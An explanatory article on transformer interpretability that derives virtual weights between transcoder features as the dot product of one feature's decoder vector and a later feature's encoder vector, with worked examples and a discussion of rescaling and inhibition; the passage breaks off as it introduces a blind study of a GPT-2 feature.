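# Virtual weights between transcoder features: the decoder–encoder product

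## The residual stream, MLP layers and transcoder features

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal steps that lead to such a prediction. Much recent work in the field describes those steps in terms of *features*, which are units that are active on few inputs and often match something a person can name, such as a Polish surname. To learn how one feature affects another, researchers usually run the model on a text and measure the effect. Virtual weights are an attempt to find the connection between two features without a text, using only the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends.

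Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, want an *input-invariant* description of what makes a feature active, meaning one that holds for the model as a whole, and a separate term for what varies from text to text. In their example, a researcher finds that on one text an earlier feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. That text alone cannot show whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether there are texts where the Polish surname feature is active and the later one stays at zero. Averaging over many texts hides what happened on each.

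### What passes between the layers

A transformer keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, at every token position. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token), and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. The vector may have a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

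Each layer has two parts, first a set of attention heads and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer then does this:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}\right)$$

The MLP therefore receives a stream that already includes the outputs of the same layer's attention heads. (In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP instead both take $x^{\ell}$ as input, in parallel.) Substituting these equations into one another, layer by layer, gives the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Each output stays in that sum, so a later component can cancel it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some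 neurons and heads do this.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $j$ runs over position $i$ and the positions before it. The attention pattern $A$ sets how much the head takes from each position, and it changes with the text. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ sets what the head copies from there and in which direction it writes the copy, and it is the same for every text.

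The MLP works on each position separately. In its simplest form it is a sum over hidden units, the *neurons*:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{n} \sigma(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n$$

Neuron $n$ takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector $k_n$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and adds its output vector $v_n$, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many current models use a gated version, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the stream. In both versions, neurons are the obvious starting point for explaining a model from its weights, because each has fixed input and output vectors.

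### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons in a language model are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 produced a short explanation covering more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, under 2 per cent. A better explainer might raise that number, but it would have to rise a great deal to cover most neurons.

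The leading explanation is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use such directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because a concept that is present looks like a faint presence of every concept whose direction overlaps with its own. If each concept is rare, though, few are present together and there is little interference. In one experiment, the network had to compress five quantities into two dimensions and recover them. When all five were usually present, it stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When they became rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. A purely linear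 network never did this, because it had no nonlinearity to filter out the faint overlaps.

Superposition is a hypothesis about the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe, and neurons can look polysemantic without it. The essay on the distinction gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers $x$ and $y$ using neurons that respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$. These neurons look mixed to a researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time, but there is no superposition because the network represents two quantities in two dimensions.

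Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only eight neurons per MLP layer fire on any token, which made the neurons fairly easy to interpret. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers, which had 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One neuron in the smaller MLP combined body-part words after "own", verbs after "they" and time expressions after "upon". So compression can produce the kind of mixture that researchers find in large models, but the experiment doesn't show whether the mixtures in large models arise in the same way.

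### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If neurons mix concepts, one remedy is to train a second, wider network that represents the concepts separately. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both do this, with nearly the same architecture. Each has one hidden layer, much wider than the residual stream, and is trained to keep almost all hidden units at zero on any given token. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained to reproduce its input, a vector of activations from the model, while a *transcoder* is trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input.

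An SAE on an MLP's output can identify which concepts the layer wrote, but the original neurons still do the computation, which makes connections hard to read from the weights. To connect an SAE feature before the MLP with one after it, a researcher has to go through all those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the effect of a small change in the earlier feature on the later one contains the derivative of the MLP, which changes with the input, so no single number describes the connection. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so the computation runs through its features instead.

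Researchers can train an SAE directly on the residual stream, whereas a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate, usually an MLP. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges this practical advantage of SAEs, although it recommends transcoders. Transcoder features do not seem to be any harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

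### The equations of a single-layer transcoder

Let $x$ be the input to the MLP layer at one token position. Feature $i$ of the transcoder has an *encoder vector* $e_i$, a *decoder vector* $d_i$ and a bias $b_i$, which is a single number. The transcoder computes

$$h_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = \phi(h_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The number $h_i$ is the feature's *pre-activation*, a linear function of the input. The function $\phi$ sets low pre-activations to zero, and the result is the *activation* $a_i$. The output $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. It is the sum of the active features' decoder vectors, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder vectors are the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the decoder vectors are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Both kinds of vector have the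 same dimension as the residual stream.

Strictly, $x$ is usually the normalised stream rather than the raw stream. Most models normalise the stream before each layer, and transcoders such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) take their input after that step. Normalisation rescales the vector by an amount that depends on the text.

Dunefsky and colleagues train their transcoders to minimise

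$$\left\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises the difference between the transcoder's output and the layer's output, $\text{MLP}(x)$. The second penalises feature activations, which are never negative, so it can simply sum them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. The loss for an SAE replaces $\text{MLP}(x)$ with the SAE's own input.

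The oldest choice for $\phi$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, explain what is wrong with it, for SAEs, though the argument carries over. Say a feature's pre-activation is about 3 when its concept is present and drifts up to 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 0.5 through, and the feature is slightly active on texts where it should be silent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 cures that, but then the feature reports 2.5 where it should report 3. Their alternative is JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature:

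$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the 0.5 becomes 0 and the 3 stays 3. A third option, TopK, keeps the $K$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so whether a feature is active depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own.

The scale of an activation is partly a matter of convention. Doubling a ReLU feature's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector doubles its activation but leaves the transcoder's output unchanged. The same holds for JumpReLU if the threshold is also doubled. The size of an activation therefore means little without the length of the decoder vector it multiplies.

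### How close the features come to the model's own units

It is hard to check whether a transcoder has found units that the MLP really uses, because in an ordinary model nobody knows what those units are. The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues makes this easier to check, because its neurons are known and few of them fire at once. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the same layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons, and compared the learned vectors with the true ones by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). For the neurons' output vectors, the transcoder's best matches averaged 0.709 and the SAE's 0.465. The transcoder arguably had the harder task, since it never receives the vector it has to produce.

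The transcoder still did better when the number of active features or the thresholding rule was changed, which suggests that its advantage did not depend on having a form identical to the layer's. The 0.709 is a greater concern, because the transcoder could in principle have copied the layer perfectly, yet its vectors still differ somewhat in direction from the true ones. The model is also tiny, with 256 entries in its residual stream.

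Neurons in ordinary models may be better units than their reputation suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Such features are a minority in each transcoder, but they are active so often that they make up around half or more of all feature activations in late layers. There are far fewer of them in early layers. A matching feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the same contexts.

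This fits with their finding that a neuron is about as interpretable as a transcoder feature when only the neuron's strongest activations are considered. The jumble appears when weaker activations are included. So in late layers, much of what a transcoder does may be to take an existing neuron and remove its noisy weaker activations. The case for transcoders is stronger in early layers and for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested specific two-word phrases and found that the best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in about three quarters of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

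### The replacement model

A transcoder for one layer is a separate network that researchers can study alongside the model or insert into it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoder features and calls the result a *replacement model*, which keeps the original embedding and attention heads. (The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the MLP outputs of later layers.) At each layer, the replacement model computes attention as before, then its features read the stream, and it adds $\hat{y}$ where the MLP's output would have gone.

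The replacement model is an approximation, and its errors compound. An imperfect output at layer 3 changes the stream that layer 4 reads, so the features there receive inputs unlike those in training. The largest version that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token in about half of their test prompts. Even when the outputs match, the replacement model may compute them differently from the original.

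In exchange, transcoder features replace the dense neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream along one fixed vector and writes to it along other fixed vectors. The only nonlinearity between reading and writing is $\phi$, which acts on the feature's own pre-activation and, under TopK, also depends on those of other features. The other nonlinear steps, the attention patterns and the normalisation, are still those of the original model.

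## Virtual weights between layers in transformer circuit theory

Before transcoders existed, Elhage and colleagues (2021) described multiplying one transformer layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights, calling the products *virtual weights*. They did not claim the algebra as new, since earlier authors had noted much of it. Their contribution was to use it to work out what a model does from its weights.

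### From a sum to a product

Ignoring normalisation, every layer begins and ends with a linear step. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix $W_I$, processes the result, multiplies that by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream. In an MLP layer, the rows of $W_I$ are the neurons' input vectors and the columns of $W_O$ are their output vectors.

Take an earlier layer 1 and a later layer 2 (the superscripts below are labels, not powers). Let $a^1$ be the list of neuron activations in layer 1, so that the layer adds $W_O^1 a^1$ to the stream. By the time layer 2 reads the stream, it also contains the embedding and the outputs of all the other layers so far. Call the sum of those $r$. Layer 2 then computes

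$$W_I^2\left(W_O^1 a^1 + r\right) = \left(W_I^2 W_O^1\right) a^1 + W_I^2\, r$$

The matrix $W_I^2 W_O^1$ is the virtual weight matrix between the two layers. The model never stores it, but it acts on the activations of layer 1 as an ordinary weight matrix would if the layers were directly connected. Its entry for a pair of neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector.

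For example, in a stream with two dimensions, an earlier neuron might have the output vector $(2, 1)$ and a later neuron the input vector $(3, -1)$. The virtual weight between them is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$, so if the earlier neuron has an activation of 0.5, it contributes 2.5 to the later neuron's input. If a layer between them adds $(-1, 4)$ to the stream, that layer contributes $-7$ and the total falls to $-4.5$, but the earlier neuron still contributes 2.5.

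The layers need not be adjacent, because a layer in between can only add to the stream. It adds a term to $r$ and leaves $W_O^1 a^1$ unchanged. That term may depend on what layer 1 wrote, and may even cancel it, but it is part of $r$ and does not enter the product. The argument would fail in most other networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that even ResNets, the most similar widely used architecture, apply a nonlinear function to their residual stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

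Layer normalisation also complicates the reading step in a transformer. A researcher can fold most of it into $W_I$, but not the rescaling, which varies with the text. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore describes virtual weights in typical transformers as correct only up to that rescaling.

### Rotating the stream

Suppose someone rotates the residual stream, replacing every vector $x$ in it with $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. To keep the model's behaviour the same, they also have to rotate every matrix that touches the stream. Each output matrix becomes $R W_O$, and each input matrix becomes $W_I R^{\top}$, which undoes the rotation before reading. The virtual weights do not change:

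$$\left(W_I^2 R^{\top}\right)\left(R\, W_O^1\right) = W_I^2 \left(R^{\top} R\right) W_O^1 = W_I^2 W_O^1$$

In the example, a quarter turn takes $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$ to $(1, 3)$. Every coordinate changes, but the dot product is still 5.

The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special meaning, or in Elhage and colleagues' terms, the stream has no *privileged basis*. Neuron activations do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons by a rotation would change the result. The rows and columns of a virtual weight matrix between two MLP layers thus correspond to particular neurons, even though the connection passes through a space whose axes are arbitrary.

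In practice, the products are also preferable to the stream itself because the stream is very crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, as do the neurons that have yet to read from it. An earlier technique, the *logit lens*, applies the model's final output matrix to the stream at intermediate layers to see how the prediction develops. Elhage and colleagues also rely on the stream's linearity, but they split the stream into a sum of terms and multiply out the weights to find what each term contributes.

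### Products for attention heads

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies models with no MLP layers and at most two layers of attention. The simplest case has no layers. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector per token, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score (a *logit*) for every possible next token. The whole model is then the product $W_U W_E$, a table with a score for each pair of tokens. At best, this table records how often one token follows another. The same product appears as one term in every larger transformer, where it often helps with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that general grammatical rules do not cover.

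An attention head has three input matrices. It uses $W_Q$ to compute a *query* at the position that receives information, $W_K$ to compute a *key* at each position it might take information from, and $W_V$ to compute the *value* that it copies. It writes with a single output matrix, $W_O$. The score that decides how much position $i$ takes from position $j$ is

$$x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

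and a softmax function turns these scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one. The four matrices thus matter only as two products: the query–key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which governs where the head looks, and the output–value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which does the copying.

These two products belong to a single head, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* rightly distinguishes them from virtual weights. $W_O W_V$ describes what one head does between reading the stream and writing to it, while a virtual weight describes the connection through the stream from one component's output to another's input. Elhage and colleagues combine the two kinds of product in the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which shows how attending to any given token in a one-layer model changes the score of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix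 has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but its large entries and summary statistics are informative. By one such statistic, based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to.

Looking through the weights in these tables also revealed many mistakes. For example, suppose a head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" does not depend on which one is the current word. It must therefore also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

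### Composition of heads

With two layers of attention, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote, and virtual weights between components come into play. Since a head reads in three ways, there is a product for each. Writing 1 for the earlier head and 2 for the later one:

$$\text{query: } \left(W_{QK}^{2}\right)^{\top} W_{OV}^{1} \qquad \text{key: } W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1} \qquad \text{value: } W_{OV}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}$$

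Each product is a large matrix. To measure the strength of a connection with one number, Elhage and colleagues divided the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of the two matrices being multiplied. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored well below random, which suggests that heads mostly do not interact with each other.

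The exceptions led to the paper's best-known finding, *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier and the current word is "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" and raises its score as the next word. It relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and writes information about "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". The induction head's key matrix reads that information, its query at the second "Aunt" matches it, and its output–value matrix copies "Sally". The key product was large for these pairs of heads, as it should be if this explanation is right. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

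The original diagram of these strengths was wrong, however, because a bug in the authors' matrix library made it show a different quantity, which happened to pick out induction heads especially clearly. The corrected diagram kept the main connection, so the mechanism still held, but it also showed other connections, including links from two of the induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

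Composition through values creates what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* calls a *virtual attention head*. When one head copies information to a position and a second head copies it onward, the pair acts like a single head with its own attention pattern, $A^2 A^1$, and its own output–value matrix, $W_{OV}^2 W_{OV}^1$. To measure how much these virtual heads matter in a two-layer model, the researchers held the attention patterns fixed and reran the model with head outputs saved from earlier runs, which let them remove the paths through two heads. The model's predictions worsened only slightly, though the researchers suspected that the effect might be larger in bigger models.

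### The difficulty with MLP neurons

The framework made little progress on MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, even though the weight products are easy to write down. In a model with one MLP layer, $W_I W_E$ describes how strongly each token directly excites or inhibits each neuron, and $W_U W_O$ describes how each neuron changes the scores of the next token. An appendix to the 2021 paper notes that the same form of equation can link the activations of one MLP layer to the inputs of a later one, which gives virtual weights between neurons. Further terms cover the information that attention heads carry between positions.

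One obstacle to using virtual weights between neurons is that they cannot be chained. The virtual weight from neuron A to neuron B stops before B's nonlinear function, and the one from B to C starts after it. Multiplying the two does not give the effect of A on C through B, because that effect depends on what B's nonlinear function does on the particular text. Attention heads are linear once their attention patterns are fixed, so a researcher can multiply straight through them.

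Earlier work on vision models showed that multiplying weights across layers can hide a neuron's influence. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) multiplied the weight matrices of adjacent layers in an image classifier, ignoring the nonlinear functions between them, to see how a neuron depends on others several layers back. These *expanded weights* were often clear and useful, but they failed for neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture. Such a neuron combines detectors for the two possible arrangements, so it responds whichever side the fine texture is on. An early neuron for fine texture excites one set of detectors at the positions where it inhibits the other. The expanded weights therefore cancel, and the early neuron appears to have no influence even though its influence is strong.

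Elhage and colleagues cite that article on the problem of giving weights a meaning, and they also call the matrices they get by multiplying out a head's weights "expanded". They do not say that virtual weights come from the article. The two ideas differ because a virtual weight between two neurons crosses no nonlinear function (again leaving normalisation aside), so computing it does not require ignoring one.

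The greater obstacle was that the authors could not tell what most neurons represented. They had some success with neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but little elsewhere. A virtual weight between two neurons is of little use if nobody knows what either neuron does. In a comment added in 2023, Chris Olah, one of the authors, called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

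### From heads to features

Later work used the same multiplication to connect other units. Ameisen and colleagues note that researchers had already derived virtual weights for attention heads, SAE features and transcoder features. A head often reads and writes in 64 or 128 dimensions at once, so a connection between two heads is a matrix that needs a summary. SAE features are much smaller units, and because each has a single direction, a connection between two of them can be a single number. Some researchers, for example, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and multiplied pairs of features through a head's query and key matrices to explain where the head attends.

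An MLP's neurons sit between an SAE feature before the layer and one after it. Transcoder features replace those neurons, so the original algebra applies almost unchanged, with decoder vectors in place of the columns of $W_O$ and encoder vectors in place of the rows of $W_I$. Dunefsky and colleagues take their description of the transformer, including the residual stream, directly from the 2021 framework. Ameisen and colleagues consider the Dunefsky paper and one by Ge and colleagues, published the same year, the closest to their own work, because both use transcoders to study connections that hold across inputs as well as those on a single prompt. The weights between transcoder features come from a trained substitute for the MLP, whereas Elhage and colleagues multiplied the model's own matrices for two heads.

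A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write at many layers, so its virtual weight to a later feature has to add up everything it writes before that feature reads. The number of connections also grows. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model has 10 million features. If these are spread evenly over the layers, there are nearly 50 trillion pairs of an earlier and a later feature. They still describe their approach as essentially the extension to MLP layers that the 2021 paper discussed.

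## The decoder–encoder product for two single-layer features

A source feature $s$ in the transcoder for layer $\ell$ can add to the pre-activation of a target feature $t$ at the same token position in the transcoder for a later layer $\ell'$. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the amount it adds, called its attribution, is the source's activation times the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. The activation varies with the text, but the dot product is the same for every text.

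### Deriving the formula

Ignoring normalisation, the target's pre-activation is

$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell'} + b_t$$

As with whole layers, split the stream $x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell'}$ into the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and the sum $r$ of everything else:

$$h_t = e_t \cdot \text{MLP}^{\ell}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}\right) + e_t \cdot r + b_t$$

The next step is to put the transcoder's estimate, $\sum_i a_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$, in place of the MLP's output:

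$$e_t \cdot \text{MLP}^{\ell}\!\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}\right) \approx \sum_i a_i \left(d_i \cdot e_t\right) + b_{\text{dec}} \cdot e_t$$

The sum runs over all the features in the layer-$\ell$ transcoder. The source's own term is its attribution to the target:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \left(d_s \cdot e_t\right) = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The virtual weight is the dot product $w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$. The only approximation is replacing the MLP with the transcoder. In the replacement model this step is exact, because the layer adds the transcoder's output to the stream. The formula covers only the source's direct contribution, and any effect through intermediate features is part of $r$.

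Dunefsky and colleagues describe the attribution as a contribution to the target's *activation*. They set the bias aside and assume that the target is active, so that they can ignore the ReLU. The sum above needs neither simplification because it concerns the pre-activation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) restates the derivation and distinguishes the two quantities, but then equates the dot product with the derivative of the target's activation with respect to the source's. That is true only while the target is active. Below its threshold, small changes in the source's activation leave the target at zero, so the derivative is zero. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) more safely defines the virtual weight as the derivative of the target's *pre-activation*. For the direct route through the stream, this derivative is the dot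 product whether or not the target is active.

Multiplying the later layer's encoder matrix by the earlier layer's decoder matrix gives every virtual weight between the two layers. The transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features each, so this product has about 604 million entries. A researcher usually wants only one row, which lists the weights from every feature in the earlier layer to a single target. Most of those 24,576 weights have no effect on any particular text, because an inactive source feature contributes nothing however large its weight. In a similar transcoder for Pythia-410M, on average only 44 of 32,768 features were active on a token. Using token embeddings in place of the decoder vectors gives a score for each token in the vocabulary, and Dunefsky and colleagues call this list of scores a *de-embedding*.

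### Why SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such number

Suppose instead that $s$ is an SAE feature on the input to an MLP and $t$ is an SAE feature on its output. The source's decoder vector is now part of the MLP's input $x$, and the target's encoder vector takes its dot product with $\text{MLP}(x)$. Using the simple form of the MLP, with input vectors $k_n$ and output vectors $v_n$, a small change in the source's activation changes the target's pre-activation at the rate

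$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s} = \sum_n \left(e_t \cdot v_n\right)\, \sigma'\!\left(k_n \cdot x\right)\, \left(k_n \cdot d_s\right)$$

Both dot products in brackets are fixed. The factor between them, the slope of neuron $n$'s nonlinear function at its current input, depends on the text. Suppose there are two ReLU neurons, and the fixed parts multiply to 3 for the first and $-2$ for the second. A ReLU has slope 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't. The source then affects the target at a rate of 3 on texts where only the first neuron is active, $-2$ where only the second is, 1 where both are and 0 where neither is. Even the sign of the connection depends on the text, which is why Dunefsky and colleagues find no fixed factor to take out of the attribution.

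A transcoder is also nonlinear, but its nonlinearity causes no such trouble because it belongs to the source feature itself. In the SAE case, thousands of nonlinear functions lie between the two features. The transcoder's nonlinear function is applied before the source writes to the stream, and it produces a single number, $a_s$. The source's direct contribution depends on the text only through $a_s$, which a researcher can study by looking at when the feature is active.

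In the two-neuron example, the average of the SAE attributions over many texts depends on how often each combination of neurons occurs in those texts. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) raise this objection to averaging for image models in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, and add that such averages take a lot of compute. They name fixed encoder and decoder weights as a key advantage of transcoders over SAEs, which is slightly misleading, since an SAE's weights are fixed too. The difficulty with SAEs comes from the MLP between the features. If one SAE is on the output of a layer and another is on the input to a later layer, the direct route crosses no MLP, so the decoder–encoder product works as it does for transcoders.

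### A worked example

Let the stream have three dimensions. Source A has the decoder vector $(2, 0, 1)$ and target T has the encoder vector $(1, 1, -0.5)$. The virtual weight from A to T is

$$2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 + 1 \times (-0.5) = 1.5$$

On a text where A has an activation of 4, it adds $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ to T's pre-activation. If T has no bias and nothing else in the stream affects it, its pre-activation is 6. With a threshold of 2, T is therefore active.

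Another source, B, has the decoder vector $(-1, 1, 2)$. Its virtual weight to T is $-1 + 1 - 1 = -1$. If B has an activation of 5 on the same text, it adds $-5$, and T's pre-activation falls to 1, which is below the threshold. T's activation is therefore zero, even though A's virtual weight is still 1.5 and its contribution is still 6.

T can also stay inactive without B. If A's activation is only 1, it contributes 1.5, which is less than T needs to fire. So a positive virtual weight means that an active source pushes the target towards firing. Whether the target fires depends on how active the source is, everything else in the stream, and the target's bias and threshold.

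### Units and rescaling

The 1.5 in the example means that each unit of A's activation adds 1.5 units to T's pre-activation. The scale of both units is arbitrary. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector, bias and threshold by a positive number $c$ and dividing its decoder vector by $c$ doesn't change what the feature writes to the stream, but it does change the feature's virtual weights. The incoming weights are multiplied by $c$ because they contain the encoder vector, and the outgoing weights are divided by $c$ because they contain the decoder vector.

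The effect on a single connection depends on which end of it someone rescales:

| Quantity | Source rescaled by $c$ | Target rescaled by $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Source's activation $a_s$ | times $c$ | unchanged |
| Virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ | divided by $c$ | times $c$ |
| Attribution $a_s w_{s \to t}$ | unchanged | times $c$ |
| Target's pre-activation $h_t$ | unchanged | times $c$ |
| Source's share $a_s w_{s \to t} / h_t$ | unchanged | unchanged |

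An attribution therefore doesn't depend on the source's scale, so attributions from different sources to one target can be compared safely. Comparing attributions to different targets is less safe, because the targets may have different scales. Dividing each attribution by its target's pre-activation removes this problem, but the resulting share needn't lie between 0 and 1. In the example with both sources active, T's pre-activation is 1, so A's share is 6 and B's is $-5$. Shares become very large when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Dividing by the target's threshold instead, if it is nonzero, also removes the dependence on scale, and it measures the contribution relative to the pre-activation required for the target to fire.

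ReLU and JumpReLU features can be rescaled individually in this way. TopK keeps only the features with the $K$ largest pre-activations, so scaling up one feature could push another out of the top $K$. Rescaling is therefore harmless under TopK only if all the features in the transcoder are scaled by the same factor.

Training also affects the scale. The loss that Dunefsky and colleagues use penalises the sum of the activations. Halving a feature's encoder vector and bias while doubling its decoder vector leaves the output unchanged but halves the feature's penalty. As written, the loss therefore always favours smaller activations and longer decoder vectors, even though this rescaling doesn't make the activations sparser. One common remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length 1. Another is to multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so that rescaling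 doesn't change the penalty. The second remedy leaves the scale free, and researchers can still rescale the decoder vectors to length 1 after training.

When decoder vectors have length 1, an activation is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the stream. In the example, A's decoder vector has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Normalising it raises A's activation from 4 to about 8.94 and lowers the virtual weight from 1.5 to about 0.67, so the contribution to T is still 6. Virtual weights from transcoders with different normalisation rules are therefore not directly comparable, even if the transcoders imitate the same layers.

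### The dot product and cosine similarity

The virtual weight is related to the cosine similarity of the two vectors by

$$d_s \cdot e_t = \lVert d_s \rVert\, \lVert e_t \rVert \cos(d_s, e_t)$$

For A and T, the lengths are 2.24 and 1.5, and the cosine similarity is about 0.45. Cosine similarity measures only how closely two directions agree, so rescaling either feature doesn't change it. Multiplying it by the source's activation doesn't give the contribution to the target, because the contribution also depends on the lengths.

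Cosine similarity is suited to judging whether two units are the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski use it to match transcoder features to neurons, comparing encoder with encoder and decoder with decoder. (Gated neurons have two input vectors, so they use the sum or difference of the two as the encoder.) A virtual weight instead compares the decoder of one feature with the encoder of another. A high value is evidence that the source feature promotes the target, even though the two may respond to quite different things.

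If all decoder vectors have length 1, the two measures rank the sources of a given target in the same order, because the target's encoder length is then a common factor. They can still disagree about which of two targets a source affects more. The target with the longer encoder vector responds more strongly to the same alignment, though it may also have a higher threshold.

### Negative weights

A negative virtual weight means an active source lowers the target's pre-activation. Activations are never negative, so an attribution has the same sign as the weight. Rescaling cannot reverse the sign because $c$ must be positive. A negative $c$ would flip both the encoder and decoder vectors, and the feature would be active on different inputs.

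A negative weight means that the source feature inhibits the target, not that the two features represent opposite concepts. For example, a feature for one sense of a word might inhibit a feature for another sense, or a feature for a common phrase might inhibit a feature for one of its words. Inhibition can't push the target's activation below zero, so once it reaches zero, further negative contributions don't change the target's output. They do increase the positive input needed to activate it.

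Inhibition is also easy to overlook. A researcher who studies a feature on the texts where it is most active will mostly see the sources that promote it, since the strongest inhibitors tend to be inactive on those texts. The search that Dunefsky and colleagues use to trace a feature back through the model adds to this bias, because it keeps the highest attributions at each step and so discards most negative ones. Virtual weights do not have this bias, and the sources with the most negative weights are candidates for what keeps the target inactive.

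### The blind study of feature 355

A natural test of fixed connections is whether someone can use them to work out what a feature does. Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on nine randomly chosen features from the layer 8 transcoder of GPT-2 small (the ninth of twelve layers, which are numbered from 0). The studies were *blind*, meaning the researchers could not see the text of any prompt and could refer to prompts and tokens only by number. They could use a hidden prompt's activations and attributions, and any information that was the same for all inputs. This was meant to guard against confirmation bias. Someone who has read the texts on which a feature fires may look only for connections that fit and overlook false leads from a faulty method.

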